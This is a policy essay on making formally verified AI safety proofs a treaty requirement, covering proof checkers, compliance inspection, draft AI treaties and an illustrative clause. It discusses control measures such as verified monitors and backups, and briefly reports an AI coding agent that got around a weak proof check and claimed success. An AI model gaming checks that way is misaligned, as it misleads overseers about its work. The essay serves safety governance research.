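# Verified-AI requirements as terms of an international AI agreement

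## Formal proof, compliance checking and the two meanings of verification

Computer scientists and arms-control specialists use the word "verification" differently. A computer scientist verifies a program by proving mathematically that it has some property, such as never dividing by zero. An arms-control inspector verifies a treaty by checking whether a state is complying with it, for example by counting missiles or examining the seals on a store of uranium. In recent years several AI researchers have argued that powerful AI systems should run only if they carry a mathematical proof of safety that a machine can check. States could write that condition into a treaty as a proof requirement, a clause that lets a class of AI systems run only with an accepted proof. The clause would need both kinds of verification, because someone would have to prove that each system is safe, and each state would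 have to check whether the others run only systems with such proofs.

To an inspector, "verification" means compliance checking, which covers all the ways one party to an agreement finds out whether another keeps it. To a computer scientist, it means producing a formal proof, a mathematical argument that a system meets a stated property, in steps so small that a machine can check every one.

### A proof in miniature

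A heated water tank is enough to show the idea. The water must never get hotter than 80 degrees. A controller reads the temperature once a minute. If the reading is 75 or lower, it switches the heater on for the next minute; if the reading is higher, it switches the heater off. The engineer who built the tank supplies two facts. With the heater on, the water never gets more than 5 degrees above the last reading before the next one arrives. With the heater off, it does not warm at all. Call the last reading T, and the temperature at any moment up to the next reading T′. Then:

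- if T is 75 or lower, T′ ≤ T + 5 ≤ 80;
- if T is above 75 but no higher than 80, T′ ≤ T ≤ 80.

So if one reading is at or under the limit, the next one is too, and a tank that starts at or under the limit stays there however many minutes pass.

The two lines above cover every possible sequence of readings, including those no tester thought to try, whereas a month of testing would show only what the tank did in that month. That coverage is why formal proof is attractive for AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by seventeen researchers, points out that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation beforehand. It argues that any test relies on the assumption that its inputs resemble those the system will meet in use, and that an AI system that could tell a test from real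 use would break that assumption.

### Specification, world model and verifier

The tank example contains small versions of the components that Dalrymple and colleagues require of what they call a guaranteed safe AI system. The specification is a precise statement in a formal language of what the system must or must not do. For the tank, it is that the temperature never exceeds 80. The world model is the formal description of the system's surroundings on which the proof relies. For the tank, it consists of the engineer's two facts about heating. The verifier produces the guarantee that the system satisfies the specification, given the world model. For the tank, the two-line argument served as the verifier.

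The proof's guarantee depends on the world model being accurate. Suppose an installer fits a stronger heater that can add 8 degrees between readings. Water at 75 degrees can now reach 83 before the next reading. The controller is the same and the proof contains no mistake, but one of its premises is now false.

The paper's definition sets a condition on each component. The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which the public should ideally settle by collective deliberation. The verifier must supply a quantitative guarantee. The world model must cover every potential future effect of the system that bears on the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. The tank's model is cautious in this way because it gives only an upper limit on the warming, and the proof holds for anything below that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a similar approach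 to human behavior, which nobody can model exactly. The world model can list a set of ways a person might behave, and the verifier must then show that the specification holds for each of them.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guarantee more broadly than formal proof. A guarantee may also be an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate of such a limit that improves as the computer runs for longer. The paper ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. Level 0 provides no guarantee, and the levels above it begin with various kinds of testing. Strong guarantees start at level 8, formal proof is at level 9, and level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for a person to read and check. Anyone drafting a treaty clause that asks for "a proof" would have to specify the minimum level that qualifies.

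The world model also allows a specification to cover outcomes. Without one, a proof can cover only the relation between a system's inputs and outputs, such as "the heater is off whenever the reading is above 75", while people care about the temperature of the water. The distance between output and outcome is much larger for a chatbot. Whether a piece of advice turns out to be harmful may depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree at the edges about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and their worked examples reflect it. For translation between programming languages, where researchers have already solved some simple instances, the specification is close to something one could write formally: the new program does what the old one did and lacks certain classes of security hole. For household robots, the specification is still an ordinary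 prose statement that no harm should come to humans.

### Hard to find, easy to check

Formal proofs take a lot of work to produce, even for fairly simple programs. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) explains this as a search problem. A written proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings, almost all of which prove nothing, grows exponentially with their length. An alphabet of only two symbols gives about 1.1 trillion strings of length 40, and proofs about real software are far longer.

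Checking a formal proof is much easier than finding one. A proof checker, a small program that accepts or rejects proofs, reads the proof once and confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, so the time it takes grows only in proportion to the proof's length. Metamath, a system for writing mathematics formally, has a checker that is 300 lines long. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this difference to a needle in a haystack, which is far harder to find than to recognise.

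The search is much shorter if the proof can be split into parts that can be found separately. Splitting a proof of length 40 into two halves cuts the number of candidates from a trillion to about two million. Good programmers already divide their work into small pieces and have a reason in mind why each piece is correct, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to use the same approach. They report that an AI system proved 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020 and that another proved 82.6% in 2022. Those figures are old, and they concern theorems that people had already stated precisely and proved, which is much easier than starting from a large program and a vague idea of what would make it safe. Human experts have produced a complete proof for a small operating-system core, seL4, but only with what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort".

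A checker is useful between rivals because its answer does not depend on who found the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that an untrusted AI may write both the program and its proof, as long as it does not write the checker. The same holds for an untrusted foreign laboratory. A government could have its own engineers read the checker's 300 lines, run them on its own computer and accept the result without trusting the laboratory. It would still have to judge for itself whether the specification and the world model are any good, because the checker takes both as given.

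It is much less clear whether anyone can produce such proofs for the leading AI systems. These systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and Tegmark and Omohundro think their inner workings are too messy for easy proof. They expect that the powerful systems which carry proofs will generally be conventional software into which AI has translated what the networks learned. Dalrymple and colleagues think the network can stay opaque, provided the verifier and world model can establish that its outputs satisfy the specification. Neither approach has yet produced a proof for a leading general-purpose model. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), techniques for understanding the inner workings of such models were still inadequate in mid-2025 to verify the models reliably to other parties.

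### Three claims under the same words

Cryptographers use "proof" and "verifier" in yet another sense. In the basic case described in a Lawfare article, one party runs an agreed piece of code on its private data and shows the result to another party, which can be certain that the right code ran on the right data without seeing the data. This is useful between competitors who guard their secrets, and the article presents it as a way for the United States and China to check each other under an AI treaty. But the proof establishes only that the computation took place as stated, even if the code is a dangerous model.

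Compliance checking concerns a state's conduct. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls it verification and defines it as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. A Prover tries to show credibly that it follows the rules, and a Verifier weighs all the available information and draws its own conclusions. Under many agreements, each state plays both roles. The Verifier in an AI treaty, which is likely to be a government, can be confused with the verifier in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which is a technical component.

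The two also produce different results, since a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, while compliance checking gives a degree of confidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines a verification mechanism as one that gives a party greater confidence that the other is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. It assumes an opposing state that may spend billions of dollars on a covert AI project and billions more on deceiving inspectors. Proof checking does not face this problem, because spending money cannot make an invalid proof valid.

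States accept the expense and intrusion of checking because some agreements are impossible without it. Harack and colleagues give the example of the late Cold War, when new methods for verifying missiles widened the range of realistic deals and eventually made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates checking compliance from responding to violations, as nuclear diplomacy does. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

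Suppose that two states, A and B, have a treaty that requires safety proofs. A's laboratory finishes a model, M, and gives B a safety certificate, a file containing the proof, the specification and the world model. B's engineers find the specification sound and the world model accurate, and the proof checker accepts the proof when they run it on their own machines. That night, A's laboratory replaces M with another model, N, on the same chips. N is more capable, has no proof, and would violate the specification within the hour. The certificate is still correct, but it covers only M, which A is no longer running.

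The identity of the running model therefore has to be checked separately. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo lists, among the claims to check, that the model in use on given chips is a specific model that has passed certain evaluations. Amodo builds tools for this kind of checking. A cryptographic proof could help, and so could attestation, a signed statement by a chip about which software it is running. Either might convince B that M produced the answers B sees. Neither would help with N if A ran it in a building B didn't know about, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* aims to account for all large-scale AI computing in a country, not only the part its government chooses to show.

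Full compliance also doesn't guarantee safety. A could run only M and give B's inspectors full access, and M could still cause a harm that the specification left out.

Compliance checking for AI is immature. Harack and colleagues judge that if states adopted rules on data-centre computations today, they could not verify compliance, but that they could after five years of serious effort. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, discuss approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure as complementary. They add that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

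### What a treaty clause would add

A national law can impose a proof requirement on the companies and agencies under one government, but that government can unilaterally repeal the law or exempt its armed forces. A treaty clause can bind rival governments to the same requirement at the same time and give each the right to check the others.

A search up to 4 December 2026 found no agreement in force that contains a proof requirement. Legal scholars regard the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, as the first binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that only the European Union had ratified it by September 2026,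 although the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan were among the signatories. A state that has signed is obliged not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it becomes a full party only when it ratifies.

The United States and China have looser arrangements. In September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes both as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps with no means of enforcement or verification. Two months later, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a further understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. That rule governs who takes part in a decision, so a state could comply fully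 while using AI systems with no formally proven properties.

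## Proposals to require proof in an international agreement

Researchers who want to require proof before powerful AI can run have so far proposed this as a rule for chips or as a research plan. Other groups have drafted AI treaties article by article, but those drafts rely on computing limits, audits and inspectors. Nobody seems to have drafted a treaty clause that requires proof.

### A rule built into chips

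Tegmark and Omohundro propose the strictest requirement, a global industry standard under which powerful chips and operating systems would run only proof-carrying code, which is software delivered with a formal proof that it meets a specification. George Necula proposed such code in his 1998 thesis for modest guarantees, such as type safety, which rules out certain errors in how a program handles its data. Under the proposed global standard, secure hardware would check each program's proof before running it and refuse any program whose proof was missing or wrong. Riskier uses would have to meet stricter specifications.

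The paper compares this to drug approval. A company must satisfy experts at the US Food and Drug Administration before it sells a medicine, and an AI developer would likewise have to show that a potentially harmful system meets standards "agreed upon by society". Enforcement would differ because the law would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that it runs nothing without a proof. Violations would then be physically impossible, so courts would not need to punish them afterwards.

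Tegmark and Omohundro would put similar checks elsewhere. In one of their scenarios, terrorists want to use AI to design and release a virus, but the design software would not produce an unsafe molecule, the DNA synthesiser would not start without a safety proof, and the drones meant to spread the virus would not take off. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then AI chips and the factories and supply chains behind them. They say that control of the chip sector could also limit how fast frontier AI advances. A government asked to join would notice that whoever runs such a standard could slow everyone else's progress.

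Tegmark and Omohundro base this strictness on Gödel's completeness theorem. Under the theorem, any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. Since even the largest computer has finitely many states, they conclude that a system with no safety proof must have some way of becoming unsafe, and that a capable adversary may find it. This argument is about whether a proof exists, but a safe program's proof might be so long that nobody ever finds it, and the chip would not run that program either.

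The proposal is written for an industry and its regulators, and it does not explain how two hostile governments would agree on the standard. Its closest equivalent to a treaty's amendment article is the "provable meta-contract", a formal rule about how other rules may change. Such a rule might set a voting procedure for updates or require all the rules under it to obey local law.

### Stakeholders who approve a shared system

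By the end of 2022, David Dalrymple (known online as davidad), the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, had already outlined a scheme that gives political negotiation a larger role. His post *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* describes a process in which human representatives first agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. AI services then help people write a formal world model and state their preferences in the model's language. A record of every edit shows which stakeholders have reviewed it, where they defer to one another and where they agree to disagree. Other software searches for plans of action that provably perform well in the model, and a bargaining step chooses among them. The stakeholders then receive reports on the chosen plan and on where the world is heading without it, and decide whether to deploy the plan, perhaps by weighted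 majority vote.

This addresses who approves the specification and the world model, which the chip standard leaves open. But the stakeholders are approving one system that they will deploy together, whose mandate a "founding coalition" might limit to some number of decades. A treaty between rivals would have to deal with many systems, each belonging to one state and possibly aimed at another. The scheme also depends on whether people can build a world model that is accurate enough for the task and that they fully understand. The post calls this speculative, though it argues that a failure would show up before deployment.

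### ARIA's plan and its revision

Dalrymple took these ideas to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, and in 2024 he marked the earlier post as largely outdated by the new programme's thesis. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposes a "gatekeeper", a set of AI tools that lets an autonomous system act only within agreed limits. Frontier models would help experts write the world model and specification, and would search for proofs that a simple, trusted checker can confirm. The autonomous system would also be trained so that proofs about it are easier to find. If the check failed during operation, a more cautious backup would take over.

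The thesis comes closest to a proof requirement in a passage on intellectual property. It explains that the modelling language and checker must be open source because they are ultimately meant for "a global assurance mechanism", through which several actors could check certificates from each other's AI systems against "internationally agreed norms". The passage describes the tools a treaty would need, but no obligation to use them. The planned cooperation was modest, consisting of workshops, research visits, joint working groups and some information sharing, particularly with countries exempt from ATAS, the British scheme for vetting foreign researchers in sensitive subjects. The exemptions cover the United States and the European Union but not China.

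The thesis also argues that better technology could make an agreement rational. In its simple game, two players each choose between mainstream AI and AI confined to systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Mainstream AI earns more but is more likely to cause an accident. The outcome depends mainly on how many years the safe path takes and what fraction of unrestricted AI's value it earns in the meantime:

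- If the path is long and earns little, neither player wants even a mutual agreement.
- In a middle range, both would prefer mutual restraint, but each gains by defecting.
- If the path is short and profitable enough, restraint is the best reply to restraint. Racing is still the best reply to racing, so each player needs assurance about the other.

Dalrymple estimated that people currently expected a path of 30 years earning 3% of the value, which falls in the first case. He hoped a successful programme would change that expectation to 13 years and 6%, which falls in the third. Much of the change comes from the shorter duration. At the thesis's discount rate of 5.33% a year, the first 30 years contain about 79% of the present value of a steady income, and the first 13 about 49%. The model is deliberately crude and assumes two identical players, which the United States and China are not.

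ARIA published a new thesis in May 2026 under a new programme director. In *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely" and that frontier AI has advanced faster than the first thesis expected. ARIA therefore cancelled the machine-learning strand, moved its £18 million to tools for formal modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity the first application. Its stated aim is now to make society more resilient. Of the proposals close to an international proof requirement, ARIA's was the only one funded by a government agency, and ARIA no longer counts on international consensus.

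One part of the new programme would still matter to a treaty. Ammann observes that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". Researchers on the programme are to study how the organisation that made a proof can pass it to another, such as a regulator. The recipient must be confident that the proof concerns the right system, and the maker may need to keep parts of it private.

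### Treaties that cap, audit or halt

The drafts written as treaties control things that are easier to measure. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would ban the development of systems above an agreed amount of computing power and start negotiations on an enforcement agency. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would allow development to continue above a computing threshold, subject to oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developer's information security and governance, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. This draft is the closest in structure to a proof requirement because it makes permission depend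 on evidence of safety. But the evidence is an auditor's judgement, which a rival state cannot check on its own computer.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI far smarter than people, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. Training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods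 on an approved list.

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but nobody can confidently predict this in advance. They use computing power as a proxy because it can be counted. A proof requirement faces the same difficulty, since it depends on knowledge that a system's makers may lack even after building it.

A formal proof could be one of several conditions for lifting the halt that MIRI proposes, but not the only one. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest are a mature field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI pursue the aims people intend) with a record of success over years, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored development project. World leaders might add others, such as measures against mass unemployment.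 A proof could help create the consensus that alignment methods work, but it would not address unemployment, and its bearing on misuse would depend on the specification.

A proof could more easily justify exceptions to the halt. The draft lets its technical body authorise activities that its director-general deems safe, including training runs above the limit, unless the United States or China vetoes them. The two governments could agree to accept a suitable proof as grounds for an exception without rewriting the treaty.

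Timing would still be a problem, because the halt applies to training and a proof about a particular neural network requires the network to exist. Training is halted partly because a dangerous model is much harder to control once it exists. A developer could get round this by proving something about the training facility, for example that no copy of the model can leave it. It could also follow Tegmark and Omohundro and use permitted AI to write conventional software with a proof, though they expect this to require AI much better at proving things than the models of 2023. A halt on AI research might delay the development of such AI, and therefore the proofs that would justify ending the halt.

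### The parts of a proof requirement

A clause must specify which systems it covers. A computing threshold is simple, but the capability it corresponds to changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 high-end AI chips can perform 10²² operations in about a week. The alternative is to cover systems by what they control, such as a power grid. That would include small programs, but the parties would have to agree on a list of uses and keep it up to date.

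The clause must then state what has to be proved. Some properties are easy to formalise, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Davidad wants a more ambitious property that would rule out some of the worst outcomes and guarantee a minimum of good ones, such as everybody keeping at least their previous standard of living. The 2024 ARIA thesis suggests limiting the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. On a power grid, "doing nothing" could mean a general blackout, and a bad controller might look harmless by comparison, so a treaty drafter would do better to name the previous controller as the baseline.

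If the guarantee is a probability, the clause must state a limit and what it applies to, such as each system per year. Suppose a treaty allows each certified system at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a disaster. With 10,000 such systems, the chance of at least one disaster in a year could be as high as 1%, because the probability that any of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. A treaty that limits only the risk of each system therefore doesn't limit the total risk, which could grow with each installation even if a state met every individual limit.

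Checking the proof is quick, but people may need months to judge the specification and world model, so it matters what happens if they don't answer in time. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a variant of MIRI's draft, published on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It treats 30 days of silence from the international agency as approval of a medium-sized training run, although the agency may extend the period. Scher and colleagues require explicit written consent from both American and Chinese inspectors, which protects against hasty approval but lets either government block the other's work.

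A reviewer cannot judge premises without seeing them, so review depends on disclosure. Scher and colleagues would require supervised access to all training code and data for monitored runs. A safety certificate might reveal less about how a developer trained its system, but the world model of a chemical plant could contain details its owner would rather keep from a foreign competitor.

Every draft also needs exemptions. The MIRI text mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A proof requirement would need one for research in particular, because developers have to run a system to study it. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan begins by using AI to discover algorithms, and that AI would presumably be a neural network without a proof. Drug regulators have the same problem and permit clinical trials before approval. Military systems are the other obvious candidate, but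 exempting them could leave the systems that rivals fear most outside the requirement.

Amendment is more complicated than in an ordinary treaty, because each proof is tied to an exact specification and world model. If the parties tighten the specification or add new situations to the world model, existing proofs may no longer suffice. If they loosen the specification, the old proofs still hold, since anything that satisfies the stricter rule satisfies the looser one. The proposal by Scher and colleagues lets a director-general change technical limits immediately in urgent cases, but the changes lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them. A similar power over specifications could shut down many certified systems at once, so operators would need time to find new proofs.

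Finally, the clause must define breach. It could count only harm as a breach, or it could count running a system without a valid certificate as a breach even if no harm results. MIRI's draft comes close to the second option by presuming that unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. Under such a presumption, an accuser does not have to show that the system is dangerous.

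### An illustrative clause

The following text is the author's own, written to show how these choices fit together. No government or organisation has proposed it.

1. This article covers any AI system that includes a model whose training used more than 10²⁴ operations, and any AI system that controls an installation listed in Annex A. A system includes the monitors and backups that operate with it.
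2. No Party runs a covered system, or lets anyone in its territory run one, without a valid safety certificate.
3. A certificate is valid if its proof sets an upper limit on the yearly probability that the system causes ten or more deaths, if the proof checker accepts that proof when another Party runs it, and if the Technical Body has approved the specification and the world model in writing.
4. The limits in all certificates in use in a Party's territory add up to no more than one in a thousand per year.
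5. The applicant shows the Technical Body the whole specification and world model. It may withhold the system's inner workings if it can show by other means that the proof concerns that system.
6. A Party may run an uncertified system for research at a declared site that has no outside connection.
7. The Parties may amend the annexes by consensus. Existing certificates remain valid for six months after an amendment.
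8. Running a covered system in violation of paragraph 2 is a breach, whether or not harm follows.

A frontier model released as a general chatbot fails paragraph 3. The proof would need a world model that describes how advice to millions of strangers might contribute to ten deaths, and nobody has one. The clause amounts to a ban on these systems, and in one respect it is harsher than MIRI's halt. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and their agreement lets people keep using them. This clause would shut them all down on the day it took effect, except at research sites. Negotiators would almost certainly demand an exemption for existing models, which would leave the most widely used systems without proof.

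The same model might pass in a different role, such as proposing actions in a grid control room while a small verified monitor blocked any that broke the safety rules and handed control to a backup. Under paragraph 1, the system includes the model, the monitor and the backup, so the proof could concern mainly the monitor and the backup. The certificate would not cover an engineer's use of the same model for advice in a chat window.

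The clause best suits a verified industrial controller, such as one that keeps a chemical reactor below a certain pressure. Engineers can measure the pressure, describe the equipment in equations and state the limit exactly. Ammann's thesis describes certifying a main controller, monitor and backup together. It also cites a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. That is good evidence for verified software components but weaker evidence for a whole plant, with its valves and operators. Such a controller probably uses far too little computing power to meet the first test in paragraph 1, so the clause covers it only if Annex A lists the plant. The total in paragraph 4 also becomes demanding when a country has many listed plants. A country with 5,000 would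 need an average limit of one in five million per plant, even if it ran no other covered system.

An open-weight model's trained numbers, or weights, are available for anyone to download. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B is an example, with an estimated 5 × 10²⁴ training operations, so paragraph 1 covers it. OpenAI could not obtain a certificate valid for every user, because users can retrain the model or build it into larger programs, creating systems that the proof did not describe. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, chips would refuse to run the model, whoever had downloaded it. Without such chips, paragraph 2 makes each government responsible for every copy running in its territory. OpenAI designed the model to run on a single 80-gigabyte chip, while MIRI's draft requires monitoring only for clusters more powerful than 16 such chips. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can feasibly stop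 people from using models whose weights are already public, and they limit only large-scale retraining. A state that signed this clause would be promising to do something they consider infeasible.

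## What a safety certificate shows, and how a valid one can mislead

Suppose a state submits a safety certificate for a controller meant to keep a chemical reactor below a certain pressure. The certificate's proof puts the chance of a disaster at no more than one in a million per year, and a foreign inspector's proof checker accepts it. The inspector now knows that the proof is valid but still has to judge how safe the reactor is.

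### Two checkers, one file

The inspector need not borrow the other state's checker. The one that Tegmark and Omohundro cite has only 300 lines, so each government can write its own from the published rules of the proof language and run it on its own machines. An inspection could then go as follows:

1. The inspector compares the specification and world model in the file, symbol by symbol, with the text that the parties approved.
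2. The inspector lists the axioms, which are the statements the proof uses without proving them. If a developer slipped in an axiom that contradicted the others, every statement would become provable, including that the reactor is safe.
3. The inspector's checker reads the proof and either accepts it or stops at a step that no rule allows.
4. The parties compare results. If their checkers disagree, at least one is faulty, and people can examine the disputed step by hand.

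ARIA describes its certificates as arguments that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. Engineers in Beijing and Washington can agree that a reactor controller's certificate is valid and still disagree about how the actual reactor will behave.

Two checkers are better than one because an invalid proof has to get past both. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if two redundant, independent parts each fail at most one time in n, they fail together at most one time in n². Two independent checkers that each wrongly accept one invalid proof in 10,000 would both accept about one in 100 million. Real checkers are unlikely to be that independent. The teams behind them work from the same rulebook, so an ambiguous rule could lead both to the same mistake, and the checkers may use the same make of chip.

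Such averages are even less reliable against an opponent. Ordinary proofs might never trigger a certain fault in a checker, but a dishonest developer could read the checker's code, find the fault and write a proof that exploits it. AI systems can exploit weak checks too. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved correct, and includes a case in which an agent got around a weak check and reported success. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann suggests that researchers formally verify the proof checkers themselves, since their soundness matters more once AI produces proofs in bulk. A government could also keep one of its checkers secret, so that nobody could search it for faults beforehand. Other states would not have to trust the secret checker, because anyone could inspect the specific step it rejected.

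### From the proof to the reactor

If nothing is wrong with the certificate or its premises, the chance of a disaster is at most the limit in the proof. Otherwise at least one of four things has gone wrong, and the chance of that is at most the sum of their separate chances. Over a year, then:

real risk ≤ p + w + s + r + c

- p is the limit that the proof establishes.
- w is the chance that the world model is wrong about the reactor or its surroundings.
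- s is the chance that the system causes a harm the specification does not rule out.
- r is the chance that a different program is running, which a state can reduce only by inspection and by hardware that identifies the program.
- c is the chance that the checker has accepted an invalid proof.

Suppose p is one in a million, w is 1%, and the other three are zero. The total is 0.000001 + 0.01, or 1.0001%. If the developer spends another year on the proof and reduces p to one in a billion, the total is still about 1%. Halving w would reduce the total 5,000 times as much as eliminating p would.

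The 1% is an upper limit, and the true risk may be much lower, since many errors in a world model are harmless. If accident records showed that one such error in a hundred ends in disaster, w would contribute only 0.01%. But that figure would come from accident records rather than the proof, and it would assume that nobody was looking for errors to exploit, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro assume that somebody is.

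No proof gives the values of w, s, r or c, so each government has to estimate them. If the state that owns the reactor thinks w is 0.1% and its rival thinks it is 5%, they can run the same checker on the same file, get the same answer, and still have risk estimates that differ by a factor of fifty.

A treaty that adds up proved limits would have the same problem. If each of the country's 5,000 plants listed under the illustrative clause has its own world model, with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 50 of the models are probably wrong, and the treaty's total does not account for them. If the plants instead share one model with the same 1% chance of being wrong, the average number of plants affected is still 50, but there is a 99% chance that the model is right for every plant and a 1% chance that it is wrong for all 5,000.

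The chance of error adds up over time in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps supports a confidence of only (1 − ε)ⁿ that the specification will hold in reality. The heated water tank takes a reading every minute, or 525,600 a year. If ε is one in a million, (1 − ε)ⁿ is about 0.59, so the proof supports only 59% confidence in a safe year. Reducing the yearly chance of error to one in a million would require an ε of about two in a trillion, and confirming that would take around a million tank-years of observation. Engineers would do better to ask how often somebody replaces a heater, because an error caused by a replacement persists from then on.

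### What world models and specifications leave out

Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. A proof about software usually assumes that memory keeps whatever the program stored there. On some memory chips, though, repeatedly reading one row can flip bits in the next, so an attacker can change data without breaking any rule the proof covers. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a chip design with a hidden capacitor that a rare instruction charges until it opens a back door. A state that buys its chips from a rival would have reason to include such hardware weaknesses in its world model.

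Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5. At level 1 the model is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. At level 3 human specialists have audited all of it, and at level 4 someone has proved that it follows from the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. This makes w zero, but it restricts the proof to claims such as "the controller never sends this command". Even complete physics would leave gaps, since whether a molecule is toxic, for instance, also depends on facts about human cells that have to be learned by observation.

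One way to lower w is to detect when the model stops fitting. In Dalrymple and colleagues' sketch of a self-driving car, monitors check during the journey whether the model's assumptions still hold. If the assumptions fail, a backup takes over, with a shorter specification and weaker assumptions about the road. This works for changes that sensors can detect in time, such as snow, but less well for a slow change in how other drivers treat the car.

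Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. The first is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. I find no weakness in that. The second is that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would need good predictions, so good models must be possible. I find this less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while the safety model must cover everything the system might do.

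Specifications can be incomplete even where they are easy to write. The agents in *The Prover Is the Judge* produced cryptographic software, whose correct behaviour published standards describe in detail. One encoder, designed to withstand quantum computers, was correct for only one of the parameter sets it was meant to support. A step that derives secret keys contained a transposition error and still passed every proof obligation. The proofs were valid, but the specifications omitted a property the software needed.

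The reactor's specification might require only that pressure stay below a limit. A controller could meet it by venting toxic gas over the neighbouring town. A system that searches hard for efficient ways to satisfy a specification is more likely than a simple one to find such a route. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for harm can fail once a system optimises against it.

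### What AI could prove about software by late 2026

For a long time, proofs took too much labor for ordinary engineering. Verifying the operating-system core seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to SoTA Letters, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

By 2025 general-purpose AI models could write some code together with a valid proof. SoTA Letters reports that, on a benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, they succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. The tasks may have differed in difficulty, but the choice of proof language probably matters a good deal, and a treaty would have to settle it. Early in 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, in the proof language Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the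 original. This property is useful but narrow. A program that did no compressing would satisfy it, and the proof does not cover malicious files that no compressor produced.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) tested an ordinary coding tool, Anthropic's Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.7, on proofs in the older language Coq. Earlier systems used specialised software to guide the AI through a proof. Claude Code was given a whole lemma, an intermediate result in a larger proof, and chose its own approach. It outperformed the specialised systems.

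Whole programs are harder to write and prove correct. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark published in August, contains 43 software projects, each with several modules, and asks agents to write both the code and the proofs. The best configuration completed 27, and 10 of the others were not completed by any configuration. The paper attributes the failures to difficulty organising a large project, since the agents were good enough at individual proofs. The benchmark largely leaves out programs in which several processes run at once and depend on each other's timing. Power grids and data centres use many such programs, so the 27 successes probably overstate how well agents would do on their software.

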